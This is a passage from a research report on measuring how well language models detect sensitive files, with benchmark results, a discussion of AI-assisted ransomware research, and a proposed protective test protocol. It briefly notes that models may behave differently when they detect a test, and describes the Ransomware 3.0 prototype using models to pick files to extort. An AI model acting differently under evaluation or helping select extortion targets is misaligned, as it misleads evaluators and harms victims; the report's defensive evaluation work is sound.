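Doubling the model's size changed the rate by about one point, reasoning changed it by about seven, and reinforcement learning changed it by 17 to 19 compared with the ordinary model. This test measures discretion, so the proportions could be quite different for recognition. Repetition can also partly make up for smaller size. In *RedacBench*, GPT-4.1-mini slightly outperformed GPT-5 when it rewrote each text seven times and GPT-5 rewrote each text twice.

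Fine-tuning has produced some of the largest gains. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to recognise credentials, and it beat GPT-4o even when GPT-4o was given examples. TorchSight's 27-billion-parameter model similarly beat larger commercial models at sorting documents. In *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, a small model trained on 200,000 ratings by Mistral Large 3 agreed with people's average ratings slightly better than Mistral Large 3 did, with an alpha of 0.737 against 0.716.

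None of these studies fine-tuned the large model for the same task. They show that a specialised small model can beat an unspecialised large one, but not that size stops mattering once both have the same training. A specialised model may also lose its advantage on kinds of data that were not in its training set.

### What does extra accuracy cost?

Dubniczky and colleagues estimated what each model would charge to read the comments in 100,000 papers, at October 2025 prices.

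| Model | Exact-match accuracy | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7% | $840 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0% | $2,016 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 80.0% | $47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | $538 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 76.7% | $34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.0% | $27 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 54.7% | $27 |

The researchers chose Qwen 72B, and the actual run cost $50.40. GPT-5 would have cost about 18 times the estimate for Qwen, and its lead may be due to chance. GPT-5 had no lead on credentials, where both models found all 50 and it raised one more false alarm than Qwen.

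The estimates may make GPT-5 look cheaper than it is. Each one is the model's input price multiplied by 672 million tokens, but providers usually charge more for output, and models that reason at length produce more of it.

The cheapest model can also cost more overall. Qwen 7B would save $20 compared with the 72B model over all 100,000 papers. But in LLMSec-DB, it raised 24 more false alarms than the 72B model on only 250 snippets that contained no credentials. At the $1 per check assumed earlier for a security officer, reviewing those alone would cost $24. Llama 3.3 70B cost the same as Qwen 7B and scored 21 points higher, so a buyer of hosted models may save nothing by choosing a small one.

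Size matters more to someone running the model on their own hardware. At four bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 3.5 GB of memory and a 72-billion-parameter model about 36 GB, not counting working space. Rahman and colleagues ran their fine-tuned models on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, at 0.19 seconds per candidate. At that speed, one card could check all 97,479 candidates in SecretBench in just over five hours.

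### Open-weight models close to the best

On LLMSec-DB, the best open-weight models scored so close to GPT-5 that 300 snippets are too few to tell them apart. In TRAP, Qwen3-VL 8B and GPT-5-mini had nearly identical scores. The gap is wider on some harder tests. On RedactionBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.71 and the best open-weight model scored 0.59.

Because smaller models perform nearly as well as larger ones, a defender can keep files in-house without losing much accuracy. Running a model locally still requires hardware and someone to maintain it, so a small clinic may be better off with a hosted service.

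Near-parity between open-weight and closed models also makes it harder for providers to prevent misuse, because a banned criminal who switches to an open-weight model loses little accuracy at finding credentials. The criminal doesn't necessarily need the largest models, since the laboratory ransomware prototype used open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The criminal may lose more accuracy on long documents or difficult redaction-style judgements, where the best closed models still have a measurable lead.

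## Do test scores hold in real file stores?

A model's precision is usually lower in a real file store than in a test, because a much smaller share of the files are sensitive. Recall may also be lower, since real files are longer, messier and more varied than test items, but recall is very hard to measure outside a test.

### Rare files and false alarms

Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 1,000 are sensitive, using a model with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The model flags 950 of the sensitive files and 9,990 of the other 999,000. Precision is 950 / 10,940, or about 9%, so staff have to open more than eleven flagged files, on average, for each sensitive one they find.

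In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

| Base rate | Sensitive files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The model is equally good in every row. Many benchmarks resemble the last row. LLMSec-DB has 200 sensitive snippets and 100 harmless ones, and a test set for *Argus* (2025), a system for finding leaked secrets, has 57 real secrets and 40 false ones. In the code data collected for *SIExVulTS* (2025), by contrast, 14% of the strings and 1% of the comments were sensitive. The rate can be far lower still, as in the image search by Carlini and colleagues, where few of the flagged pictures were sensitive.

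Small benchmarks also can't measure the very low false-positive rates that a large scan requires. For half of the alerts to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the model in the example would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. A model that raises no false alarms on n harmless items could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false credential alarms on the 250 LLMSec-DB snippets without credentials, so its false-positive rate could be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, even with perfect recall, its precision would be about 8% at a base rate of 0.1%. A tester would need about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

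Companies can reduce the problem by starting with folders where sensitive files are common. If 10% of the files in a personnel folder are sensitive, the same model has 91% precision on that folder. But this does little to find sensitive files in unlikely places, such as a forgotten copy of a payroll sheet in a folder of holiday photos.

A second check of each alert also helps. GitHub had a model look at how a suspected secret is used in the surrounding code, which removed 75.76% of 1,500 alerts that customers had confirmed were false. The same reduction would cut the 9,990 false alarms in the example to about 2,420 and raise precision from 9% to 28%, provided the check discarded no sensitive files. GitHub's percentage doesn't show whether the check would discard any, because it was measured only on false alarms.

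### The audit of 100,000 arXiv papers

Dubniczky and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 arXiv submissions, about 3.6% of the archive. About 18% of these had no usable comments in their source files. The researchers collected more than 12 million comments from the rest, removed empty, repeated and purely technical ones, and ran Qwen-2.5 72B on the remaining comments, about 6.6 million. They also searched for known patterns and examined uploaded files that the finished papers didn't use.

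Qwen flagged 9,926 papers, many of them for more than one reason.

| Label | Findings | Checked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 6,984 | About 10% |
| Peer review | 3,386 | About 10% |
| Disputes between co-authors | 3,283 | About 10% |
| Network identifiers | 106 | All |
| Credentials | 47 | All |

The credential count may be slightly too low. A more detailed breakdown in the same study lists 58 papers with the credential label, 11 more than the total, and 11 fewer disputes, so 11 findings were probably counted under the wrong label.

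The researchers checked findings by reading them and never tried to log in with a password. They don't report how many of the checked findings were wrong, so the audit gives no figure for precision.

The audit offers a way to test whether a benchmark's false-positive rate carries over to real files. On LLMSec-DB, Qwen raised two false credential alarms on 250 snippets, or 0.8%. At that rate, it would have raised about 650 false alarms on the 81,600 papers with usable comments. It reported credentials in at most 58 papers, so its false-positive rate per paper was below 0.1%. A precision forecast based on the benchmark would therefore have been much too pessimistic. Part of the gap comes from automatic filters, which removed some false alarms from the audit's results, and the benchmark's harmless snippets may also be unusually difficult.

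Qwen's recall in the audit is unknown because Dubniczky and colleagues don't report checking the papers it didn't flag. They expect it missed some secrets that were encoded or split into pieces. Qwen found all 50 credentials in the benchmark, but the researchers modelled those on kinds of leak they had already noticed, so that result doesn't establish its recall in the audit.

Reading a modest sample of the unflagged papers wouldn't have measured recall precisely either. If the researchers had read 1,000 of the roughly 71,700 unflagged papers with comments and found no credentials, up to 0.3% of the 71,700, or about 215 papers, could still have contained some. Recall could then have been anywhere from about 20% to 100%.

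### Encoded and disguised data

Someone can try to get data past a DLP tool by changing the data's form, for example by reversing the text. Data also changes form for innocent reasons, as when email programs convert attachments to Base64.

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DataSIR*, tested how well models cope with such changes. They collected 131,890 samples in 26 categories of sensitive data and applied 21 transformations, from Morse code to inserted characters, to the categories each one suited. The full dataset contains 1,647,501 samples. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best.

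| Form of the data | Category correctly named | Original text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 95.1% |
| All transformations | 64.4% | 75.3% |
| URL encoding | 86.0% | 97.5% |
| Base64 | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| Braille | 52.7% | 46.5% |
| Binary | 18.0% | 98.0% |
| Hexadecimal | 16.0% | 0.0% |

The average fall of eight percentage points only roughly measures the effect of disguise, because each transformation covers a different mix of categories. For instance, the binary and hexadecimal samples consist entirely of two kinds of number that identify phones and SIM cards. Gemini decoded almost all of the binary samples but often mistook them for other numbers, such as personal IDs. A DLP tool would probably still have blocked the misidentified numbers.

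The older tools named the right category less than 5% of the time, compared with over 60% for the language models. Mo and colleagues report that Gemini's F1 was above 90% for email and web addresses but generally below 40% for passport and driving licence numbers. These scores may understate performance on ordinary documents, because the samples come with little surrounding text, whereas a real form would usually have the word "passport" next to the number. The test is a poor measure of false alarms, because all its samples belong to sensitive categories, while real file stores also hold a great deal of harmless encoded text.

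### Long documents

Models often do worse when the same kind of item appears in a longer text. In Gu's multiple-choice test on personal details, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 58% with 1,000 tokens of text to 36% with 128,000, even though the model accepts up to about 10 million tokens. Qwen3 235B did consistently worse when each kind of detail appeared only once, as a password usually does in a long manual.

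Gu attributes the decline to the way these models divide their attention. At each step, a model gives every token i a score s_i, and the share of attention that goes to the set of relevant tokens R is

A = Σ_(i in R) exp(s_i) / Σ_(all i) exp(s_i)

If the number of relevant tokens stays fixed while the text grows, the denominator grows and A shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the length of the text. The proof assumes that the scores of irrelevant tokens follow the same distribution at every length, and it covers only one of a model's many layers. Measured accuracy falls much more slowly than A. GPT-5.2 lost only nine points when the text became 128 times longer, so dilution explains at most part of the drop.

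In *PII-Bench* (2025), F1 for finding personal data fell from 0.85 to 0.52 once a text described more than five people, so models may also do poorly on personnel files and committee minutes that describe many people.

One remedy is to cut documents into short pieces. Qwen3 235B identified every social security number, email address, postal address and web address in Gu's passages of about 150 tokens, although it had also generated those passages. But each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. A harmless report of 15,000 tokens makes 100 such pieces, and with a 1% false-positive rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Cutting may also separate passwords from the heading that labels them as examples.

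### Scans and unusual file types

Many DLP tools convert a scan to text before they look for anything sensitive, and they lose some of the data in the conversion. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) measured this loss on 500 pages of real business documents, such as invoices, letters and printed emails. Amazon's text reader missed 14.6% of the names, contact details and reference numbers, and Tesseract missed 17.9%. A detector that relies on the converted text therefore can't exceed about 85% recall for these items. Recall for whole files may be higher, since most pages contain several identifiers.

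The study's headline result looks much worse, with even the best systems leaving at least one of these identifiers exposed on 96.8% of pages. An identifier counted as exposed unless the system named its type correctly and drew a box that fitted it closely. The overlap between the drawn box and the correct one had to be at least 75% of the total area they covered. GPT-5.5 failed mostly on the fit. Its boxes touched about 97% of the identifiers, and about 99.5% when it could zoom in on parts of the page. Touching an identifier doesn't prove that the model recognised it, but the result suggests that GPT-5.5 is far better at noticing personal data in scans than at blacking it out.

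The open-weight models Qwen3-VL 32B and InternVL3 38B gave fully usable output for only 67% and 54% of pages, respectively. The test pages are all American business documents with little handwriting, so they leave out much of what a hospital or law firm stores.

Files can contain sensitive data that isn't visible on the page. The arXiv audit found 631 images with hidden data recording where they were taken. A model that receives only the picture can't detect this data.

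### Secrets split across files

A password in one file may open a system named only in another file. Basak, English and colleagues (2024), in *AssetHarvester*, studied how often this happens with database passwords in public code. They tried to match 2,114 passwords to databases and found no match for 323 (15%), even after searching other files. In a sample of 100 matched passwords, 93 were in the same file as the database's address and seven were in a different file.

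The missing address matters most for judging value. In one of their examples, the password "123456" protected a customer database reachable from the internet, while a stronger-looking password protected a test database on a developer's machine. A model given only the passwords might easily rank the second as more valuable.

Offices may split secrets more often than programmers do, since people are commonly told to send a password separately from the file it opens. A model given both files may still not connect them. *CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) asked questions that required combining financial, medical or police records. Every kind of system it tested made substantial errors, even when given the right records. Most errors came from selecting the wrong records or misreading the conditions in the question. This is only indirect evidence, because the systems were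 answering questions about data rather than searching for secrets. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) comes closer by testing whether models notice weak clues that together reveal a personal fact, but it places all the clues in one document.

### Tidy tests and messy text

*Finding leaked passwords with AI* reports that GitHub's first password detector, built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, worked reasonably well on the company's own test cases but failed badly in some customers' code. It had trouble with file types and structures that are rare in ordinary programming. GitHub then added customers' reports to its tests, changed the models and instructions, and rescanned real projects to compare versions. False alarms fell by as much as 94% in some organisations, and very few real passwords went undetected as a result. GitHub gives no figures for the original failure.

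*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, all containing invented personal details. The messy texts had typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. Recall fell from 92% on the tidy texts to 79% on the messy ones, while precision stayed at about 92%. Recall for places fell from 94% to 47%, and recall for credit card numbers fell from 100% to 54%.

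Some of these losses are less serious in practice because a DLP tool would still have flagged the text. The model often labelled card numbers as social security numbers, and in one example it treated a city as part of a street address. The study counts both as misses. Larger models may also cope better with typos.

Invented data isn't always easier than real data. For *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) generated records in 25 languages with 51 types of personal data, some of it abbreviated or partly masked. The best of the five systems they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an F1 of only 0.64. *PII-Bench* found consistent results on its invented texts and on 100 examples based on the public profiles of 20 AI researchers, though public profiles are much tidier than most office files. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) describes a small detector that was trained entirely on invented text and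 beat its rivals on real legal and medical documents. Invented text can therefore be realistic enough to train a good detector, but this doesn't show that scores on invented text predict scores on real files.

### Data the models may have seen before

Tests on real text have a different weakness, which is that models may have been trained on that text. *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020) explains that researchers keep using the Enron emails because they are one of the few real collections that contain several kinds of sensitive information and have been released almost unaltered. A model trained on accounts of the company's collapse can use them to help identify the deals Enron wanted to hide, but it would have no such accounts to draw on for the paint maker's files.

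*RedacBench* labeled the Enron emails long after they became public, so a model trained before the labeling could have seen the emails but not the correct answers. Newer models may have seen both. Dubniczky and colleagues published LLMSec-DB online, so its scores also become less trustworthy as newer models train on the web, even though its snippets are invented.

How much familiarity with the test text raises scores for judging sensitivity is unknown. The nearest evidence is about memorization. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that larger and longer-trained models repeat more personal information from their training data. If familiarity does raise scores, it may help large models most and so exaggerate the benefit of size.

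Testing on newly released documents reduces the risk that a model has already trained on them. The Kennedy files, for example, probably came out too late for most of the models that Carlini and colleagues tested to have trained on them in that form. A company can reduce the risk further by testing a model on its own recent internal files, which no public model should have trained on, but someone who knows the business has to label them first.

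## How can the skill be measured without building attack tools?

A tester can measure this skill by giving a model a fixed set of files and asking it to label them, rank them and give its reasons. The model has no tools or network connection, so it can't search live systems, try a password or move data. The tester also doesn't ask it to write to a victim or set a demand.

### Stopping at the judgement

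The tester loses little by stopping at this point, because the later steps of an attack depend on other skills. Copying a file to another computer takes some programming and a weakness in that computer's security, and a successful copy does not show that the model picked the right file. A fixed set of files also makes comparisons fairer, since two models that search a live system may never see the same files.

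The answers are also useful to a defender, because the paint maker's security team would want the same list to decide which files to lock first. Each reason should identify the people or organisation that a leak would hurt and the kind of harm, such as "twelve employees, because the sheet lists their diagnoses". It should leave out how to exploit the file, since that would help a criminal without making the answer easier to mark.

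A fixed-file test leaves out what the defender knows about the company. The tester can supply some of that knowledge in a fact sheet, and should score the model both with and without the sheet.

### Where the files come from

| Source | Realism | Privacy | Risk that models have seen the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded corpus about invented companies | Depends on the writers, and often too tidy | Exposes nobody if the writers copy nothing | Low until someone publishes it |
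| Released historical records | High for their time and place | Exposes real people, few of whom agreed | High for well-known collections |
| A consenting organisation's own files | Highest | Exposes employees and customers to the testers | Very low |

*LLM-Redactor* (2026) uses a seeded corpus of 1,300 short texts with 4,014 labelled items, all fabricated, which anyone can regenerate exactly from the same starting number. In 200 of the texts, the writer identifies a person or organisation without giving a name or number, for example by mentioning a company's finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. These texts are a good test of judgement because a model can't rely on format.

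However, all 1,300 texts come from just 64 templates. A model that understands one text will probably understand the others from the same template, so the corpus contains less information than its size suggests. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of texts, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two texts from the same template. The corpus has 500 texts of ordinary prose from 18 templates, or about 28 per template. If ρ were 0.5, they would give roughly the same precision as 35 texts written separately.

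People who invent test data also have to guess how common sensitive items are in real data. *Hardening x402* (2026), which tests a privacy filter for payments by AI agents, includes personal data in 36% of its 2,000 invented samples. The paper states that this rate is an estimate and that the filter's scores may not carry over to real traffic.

Invented credentials must look real but give access to nothing. Dubniczky and colleagues discarded email addresses at example.com, a domain reserved for illustrations, before reporting their findings from arXiv, and a good model would probably ignore such addresses too. A tester can create an API key on a test account and then cancel it, or generate a private key that no system uses. Identity numbers are harder to invent safely. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of Russian and British documents, uses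 invented numbers that pass the same arithmetic check as real ones, so a few could match a living person's number by chance. The risk to that person is small because the rest of the record is invented too.

Released records contain the half-finished sentences and private jokes that writers of test files tend to leave out, but they come with restrictions and gaps. McKechnie and colleagues compare three collections. The Enron emails are free, but their publishers have removed some messages at former employees' request, so a tester should state which version they used. Avocado, a set of emails from a defunct technology company, costs about $1,500, and its licence forbids sharing the documents with paid participants. Its sensitivity labels reflect the views of two fictional people with different attitudes to risk, which makes the point of view explicit. The third collection, from a 2010 legal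 search competition, has expert labels for relevance and legal privilege, but few documents have both.

An organisation's own files are the best check on whether a score carries over to real work. The organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines and publish only the totals. But other researchers can't check the labels, and one organisation's filing habits may be unusual.

*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) offers a compromise. Its developers modelled invented case notes on private records about addiction, eviction, domestic violence and similar matters. They keep the real notes private and share the invented ones only with researchers they approve individually, for noncommercial work. Notes made this way can be more realistic than notes written from imagination, but the developers have to check that none of them reveals a real client's story.

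For most purposes, a seeded corpus is the best choice for the main score, and a smaller test on one or two organisations' own files can check that score. The Enron emails are more useful for comparing new results with old ones than for ranking the newest models.

### Consent and passive verification

Testing with real files raises the question of whose permission the tester needs. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), written with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the ethics of medical research to computer research. Under its principles, researchers should respect the people their work affects, weigh harms against benefits, distribute burdens fairly, and obey the law while being open about their methods. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Bailey and Kenneally, 2012) makes clear that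 the report is not official department policy, so the report's authority depends on universities, journals and researchers choosing to follow it.

Under these principles, one person's consent doesn't cover the rest of a group, and consent to one use of data doesn't cover another. The paint maker's director can let a tester into the shared drive, but that doesn't mean Keller has agreed to let a stranger read her doctor's note. Asking everyone mentioned in a million files is impossible. An ethics board can waive consent if the risk to people is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm their rights or welfare, and the research would otherwise be impracticable. Such a waiver is easier to justify if the files stay on the company's machines and only people who already have access read them.

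Data that anyone can download may still need an ethics review if it identifies people. This matters for the arXiv audit, whose legal argument relied partly on a GDPR exception for data that a person has manifestly made public about themselves. The exception fits an author who uploads their own telephone number much better than one who leaves a reviewer's remarks or a colleague's password in the upload.

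Dubniczky and colleagues never tried the passwords they found, a rule they call passive verification. This rule protects account owners and keeps researchers from entering systems without permission. It also means the audit counts apparent credentials without confirming that they work.

The rule is harder to apply to links. The researchers found nearly 650 links to private files on cloud storage services, and when they checked them, about two thirds opened without a further login. They say they did not scrape or share private content, yet they list the kinds of document behind the links, such as unpublished manuscripts and survey records. They may have learned this from titles alone, but a tester who wants to stay clearly within the rule should decide in advance whether anyone may look at the page that opens.

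The researchers told arXiv about the problem on 12 December 2025, contacted authors about the most serious leaks where they could, and planned to delete the leaked data they had found. A list of other people's passwords is dangerous for as long as it exists, and *The Menlo Report* advises destroying risky data once researchers no longer need it.

### What a working prototype added

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of judgement as one step in a working attack, which they ran on isolated machines at New York University. They tested two open-weight models from the same family, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, on 30 sets of 200 to 500 files. Each set had ten sensitive files among harmless ones.

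| Computer | Sensitive files found, 20B model | Sensitive files found, 120B model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
| All | 63% | 69% |

The models judged files by their type, name and location, without reading the contents. Some answers were easy, because one of the sensitive files was called "Family_SSN_List.csv" and one of the harmless ones was called "cat-829.jpg". On the controller, many sensitive files held settings that keep a machine running safely, and it is hard to tell how important such a file is from its name.

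These percentages are recall. Raz and colleagues don't report how many harmless files the models flagged, so the precision is unknown. The six-point gap between the models could be due to chance, since each had only 300 sensitive files to find, although the larger model was ahead on all three kinds of computer. The paper also defines success at this step as finding all ten files and reports that the larger model succeeded in 29 of its 30 runs, which is inconsistent with 69% recall.

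At a later step, the larger model refused between 68% and 86% of requests, depending on the computer, while the smaller one refused none. The larger model completed that step in 10% to 40% of runs, and the smaller one in 90% to 100%. Judged by completion rates alone, the smaller model would have seemed far more capable.

The prototype did reveal things that a fixed-file test can't. The steps of an attack could follow one another without a person directing them, and a missed file or a refusal didn't necessarily stop the rest. The attack also left unusually faint traces on the computer because it touched only the selected files. Defenders can use that finding, for example by monitoring access to their most sensitive files rather than waiting for a burst of disk activity.

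But a list of file names and an answer key would have been enough to measure recall, and would have produced the same 63% and 69%. Such a test could also have counted false alarms and measured how much the scores improved when the models read the files.

Building the prototype also carried a risk that the researchers didn't fully control. They meant to keep it in the laboratory, but during final testing they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and the security company ESET found it there. ESET announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware and learned two days later that it was academic work, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that the researchers withheld many of their scripts and records for fear of misuse. ESET had thought the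 code looked unfinished, and there is no sign that anyone used it against a victim.

Research on how well models recognise sensitive files doesn't justify building a prototype attack tool, though research on detecting attacks may sometimes do so. A safer test that takes fewer resources measures this skill better.

### Separating ability from willingness

The task description should give the model a protective reason to read the files, such as helping a company's privacy officer decide which ones to restrict. Asking which files would be best for blackmail would mostly measure whether the model refuses to help with blackmail. The description should also tell the model to treat the fictional company as real, because otherwise the model could reasonably answer that an invented password is harmless.

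Some models will still refuse. The tester should record each response as a judgement, a refusal or a technical failure, such as an answer that breaks off halfway. With S sensitive files, of which the model finds TP and refuses R, its recall lies between two limits:

lowest recall = TP / S

highest recall = (TP + R) / S

Suppose a model finds 255 of 300 sensitive files, misses 15 and refuses 30. Its recall is between 85% and 95%, depending on how many of the refused files it could have identified. Among the files it answered, recall is 255 / 270, or 94%, but this is a fair estimate of its ability only if the refused files were about as hard as the others.

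A refusal can show recognition, since a model that declines to read a sheet "because it contains medical details" has detected those details. But the same model might also refuse a harmless leaflet about asthma. To check, the tester can compare refusals on sensitive files with refusals on harmless files about the same subjects. If the model refuses 30 sensitive files and 28 harmless ones, it is reacting to the subject rather than the sensitivity of the data.

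Quiet refusals, in which a model may skip a file, answer vaguely or call everything harmless, are harder to count than open ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends searching the records for typical refusal phrases and reading a sample by hand. It also acknowledges that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals. Another check is to repeat the test with a neutral task description, such as sorting the files for an archive. If recall differs a lot between the two descriptions, at least one score reflects something besides ability.

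The tester may reword the task description on practice files to reduce refusals, but should record every version. The tester should not use text designed to defeat a model's safeguards, because it would help attackers and can backfire, as it did on PasswordEval when GPT-4o withheld more information from authorised users.

Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. The International Network advises reporting any case where a model's output mentions this, but warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. More natural files reduce the problem but can't rule it out.

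### A sample protocol

The following design would let a small research group measure recall, false alarms and ranking for several model sizes.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Invented organisations | A paint maker, a clinic and an accounting firm for the final test, and a fourth organisation for practice |
| Final test files | 6,000, or 2,000 per organisation |
| Sensitive files | 300: 100 with credentials, 100 with personal data and 100 with trade secrets |
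| Base rate | 5% |
| Harmless twins | 300, each closely resembling one sensitive file |
| Ordinary harmless files | 5,400 |
| Practice files | 400 |
| Ranking test | 30 sets of 20 files, which three experts rank by likely harm |
| Human baseline | Five people who each judge the same 240 files |
| Pattern-matching baseline | A regular-expression scanner and a commercial DLP tool |
| Models | Four sizes from one open-weight family, plus two hosted models |
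| Repeats | Three per file, with the average as the score |

Writers give each sensitive file a harmless twin that differs in one important fact. In half of the pairs, that fact is in the file itself. For example, one note gives the password for the accounts server, and its twin gives a password labelled as a sample. In the other half, the difference appears only in the fact sheet, which might list one of two servers as switched off. The writers use each outline for at most two sensitive files.

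A model can be scored by the share of pairs in which it flags the sensitive file and passes its harmless twin. A model that flags everything has perfect recall but gets no pairs right, and one that flips a coin for each file gets a quarter of them right on average. Without the fact sheet, a model can get more than about half of the pairs right only by luck. Its improvement with the sheet shows how well it uses outside facts.

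**Labelling.** Two reviewers independently read the fact sheets, all 600 paired files and 600 randomly chosen ordinary files. The files are in mixed order, and the reviewers don't know which ones the writers meant to be sensitive. They mark the passage that led to each decision, as participants in McKechnie and colleagues' study had to do for emails they rated relevant. A third reviewer settles disagreements. Files that remain in dispute get their own category and don't count towards recall or false alarms.

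The testers publish how closely the reviewers agreed before any discussion (Krippendorff's alpha), separately for each kind of data. If agreement is high for credentials and low for trade secrets, a model's trade secret score mostly measures its agreement with one group's opinion. The reviewers must finish before they see any model's answers. Brynjólfsson and colleagues had language models help with the first pass over documents with hundreds of items. This saves time, but it could bias an answer key toward the answers models tend to give.

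Reading only 600 of the 5,400 ordinary files can miss mistakes, such as a real secret that a writer put in a file meant to be harmless. So after the test, the reviewers read every ordinary file that any system flagged, mixed with an equal number that none flagged. If they read only flagged files, they would expect to find something and might accept the flags too readily.

**Practice and final runs.** The testers use the fourth organisation's files to choose the wording of the task, then keep that wording fixed. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but adds that the number of files matters more than the share. Four hundred files are plenty for choosing instructions but far too few for fine-tuning a model. Splitting by organisation also keeps closely related files from appearing in both the practice and final sets.

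Each model judges one file at a time, so the base rate can't influence its answers. The testers can then use recall and the false-positive rate to calculate precision for a company where 1% or 0.1% of files are sensitive. They also repeat the test on the paint maker's files with every name changed, because Kearns notes that trivial changes such as new names have shifted models' scores on other benchmarks.

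**Baselines.** Each of the five people sees equal numbers of sensitive, twin and ordinary files, with the same fact sheets and instructions as the models. Some of the five should handle confidential records at work, since a comparison with untrained volunteers would make the models look better than they are. Comparing the models with the DLP tool shows what a company would gain by switching to a language model. It is also useful to test a simple word-count classifier trained on the practice files. If it scores nearly as well as the language models, the wording of the invented files probably reveals the answers.

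At 90% recall, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.4 points for all 300 sensitive files and ±5.9 points for the 100 files of one kind. Two model sizes would have to differ by about five points in overall recall for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If none of the 5,400 ordinary files raised a false alarm, the testers could estimate that the false-positive rate is below 0.06%.

These figures assume that the files are independent. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can misstate uncertainty, often because they rely on unstated assumptions. A safer method is to draw groups of related files at random, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Three organisations are too few to represent all companies, so the testers should also report each organisation's results separately.

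**Cost.** The human work would take 150 hours, or $4,500 at $30 an hour, not counting the time to write the files or check the alarms. At two minutes per file, the two reviewers need 40 hours each for the main labels, and the five people in the human baseline need eight hours each. Ranking adds 30 hours in total if the experts take 20 minutes per set. Running a model costs much less. Running all 6,000 files three times with the fact sheet and three times without it would use 54 million input tokens, at an average of 1,500 per request. At the October 2025 prices in the arXiv study, those tokens would cost about $4 with Qwen-2.5 72B and $162 with Claude Sonnet 4, plus a charge for the answers.

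The testers should write down their main measures and comparisons before the final run. With three kinds of data, six models and several scores, someone who chose them afterwards could almost always find an impressive difference.

### Is likely harm a good proxy for criminal value?

The protocol ranks files by the harm a leak would do rather than by their worth to a criminal, so a high score might be a poor measure of how much a model would help an extortionist. Benchmarks only estimate the ability people care about, a general problem that Kearns describes and researchers call construct validity. Carlini and colleagues expect tailored threats, which suggests a large gap here, because the most profitable threat may depend more on someone's marriage or job prospects than on the type of file.

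Criminals also need less accuracy. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of an attacker's attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

The proxy is good for some data, such as a working administrator password, which ranks near the top for both the company and a thief. The proxy is weaker for the letter about a miscarriage, or for a supplier's notes that offer a way into another firm.

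Most uses of the test don't require the proxy. A company choosing a DLP tool and a hospital deciding whom to notify first both want to know about harm. A researcher studying value can ask about a lawful party, for instance which files a regulator would most want to see.

Researchers can also measure directly how closely the harm ranking matches usefulness to criminals. A panel of breach responders, who have seen many real threats, could rank the files in each of the 30 sets by how likely an extortionist would be to mention them. The researchers would then compare the panel's ranking with the harm ranking and publish only the correlation. A high correlation would support using the harm ranking as a rough indicator of criminal usefulness. Until someone does this, a score on the protective test is good evidence that a model recognizes sensitive data, but weak evidence about criminals' profits.

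### Could a public benchmark train a sorting tool?

Labelled files that can test a model can also train one. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write documents with labelled sensitive passages, then fine-tuned Phi 3.5, a much smaller model, on those documents to redact text. Learning to redact sensitive passages also teaches a model much of what it needs to find passages to steal, and a model as small as Phi 3.5 can run where no provider can monitor its use.

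But the same study suggests that another benchmark would add little to what criminals can already do. The researchers didn't need anyone else's labelled files, because a commercial model wrote theirs. The protocol's 6,000 files would also be a small training set compared with the 24,000 labelled strings that Rahman and colleagues used. A criminal who wants a sorting tool can already adapt products and datasets made for privacy work.

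Testers should protect the expert rankings more carefully than the plain labels. Collections of files that specialists have ranked by importance are rare, and a thief would find them more useful than another list of passwords.

| Publish | Share with approved researchers | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The design, task description and file counts | The 400 practice files and their labels | The 6,000 final test files and their labels |
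| About 60 sample files | The scoring program | The expert rankings |
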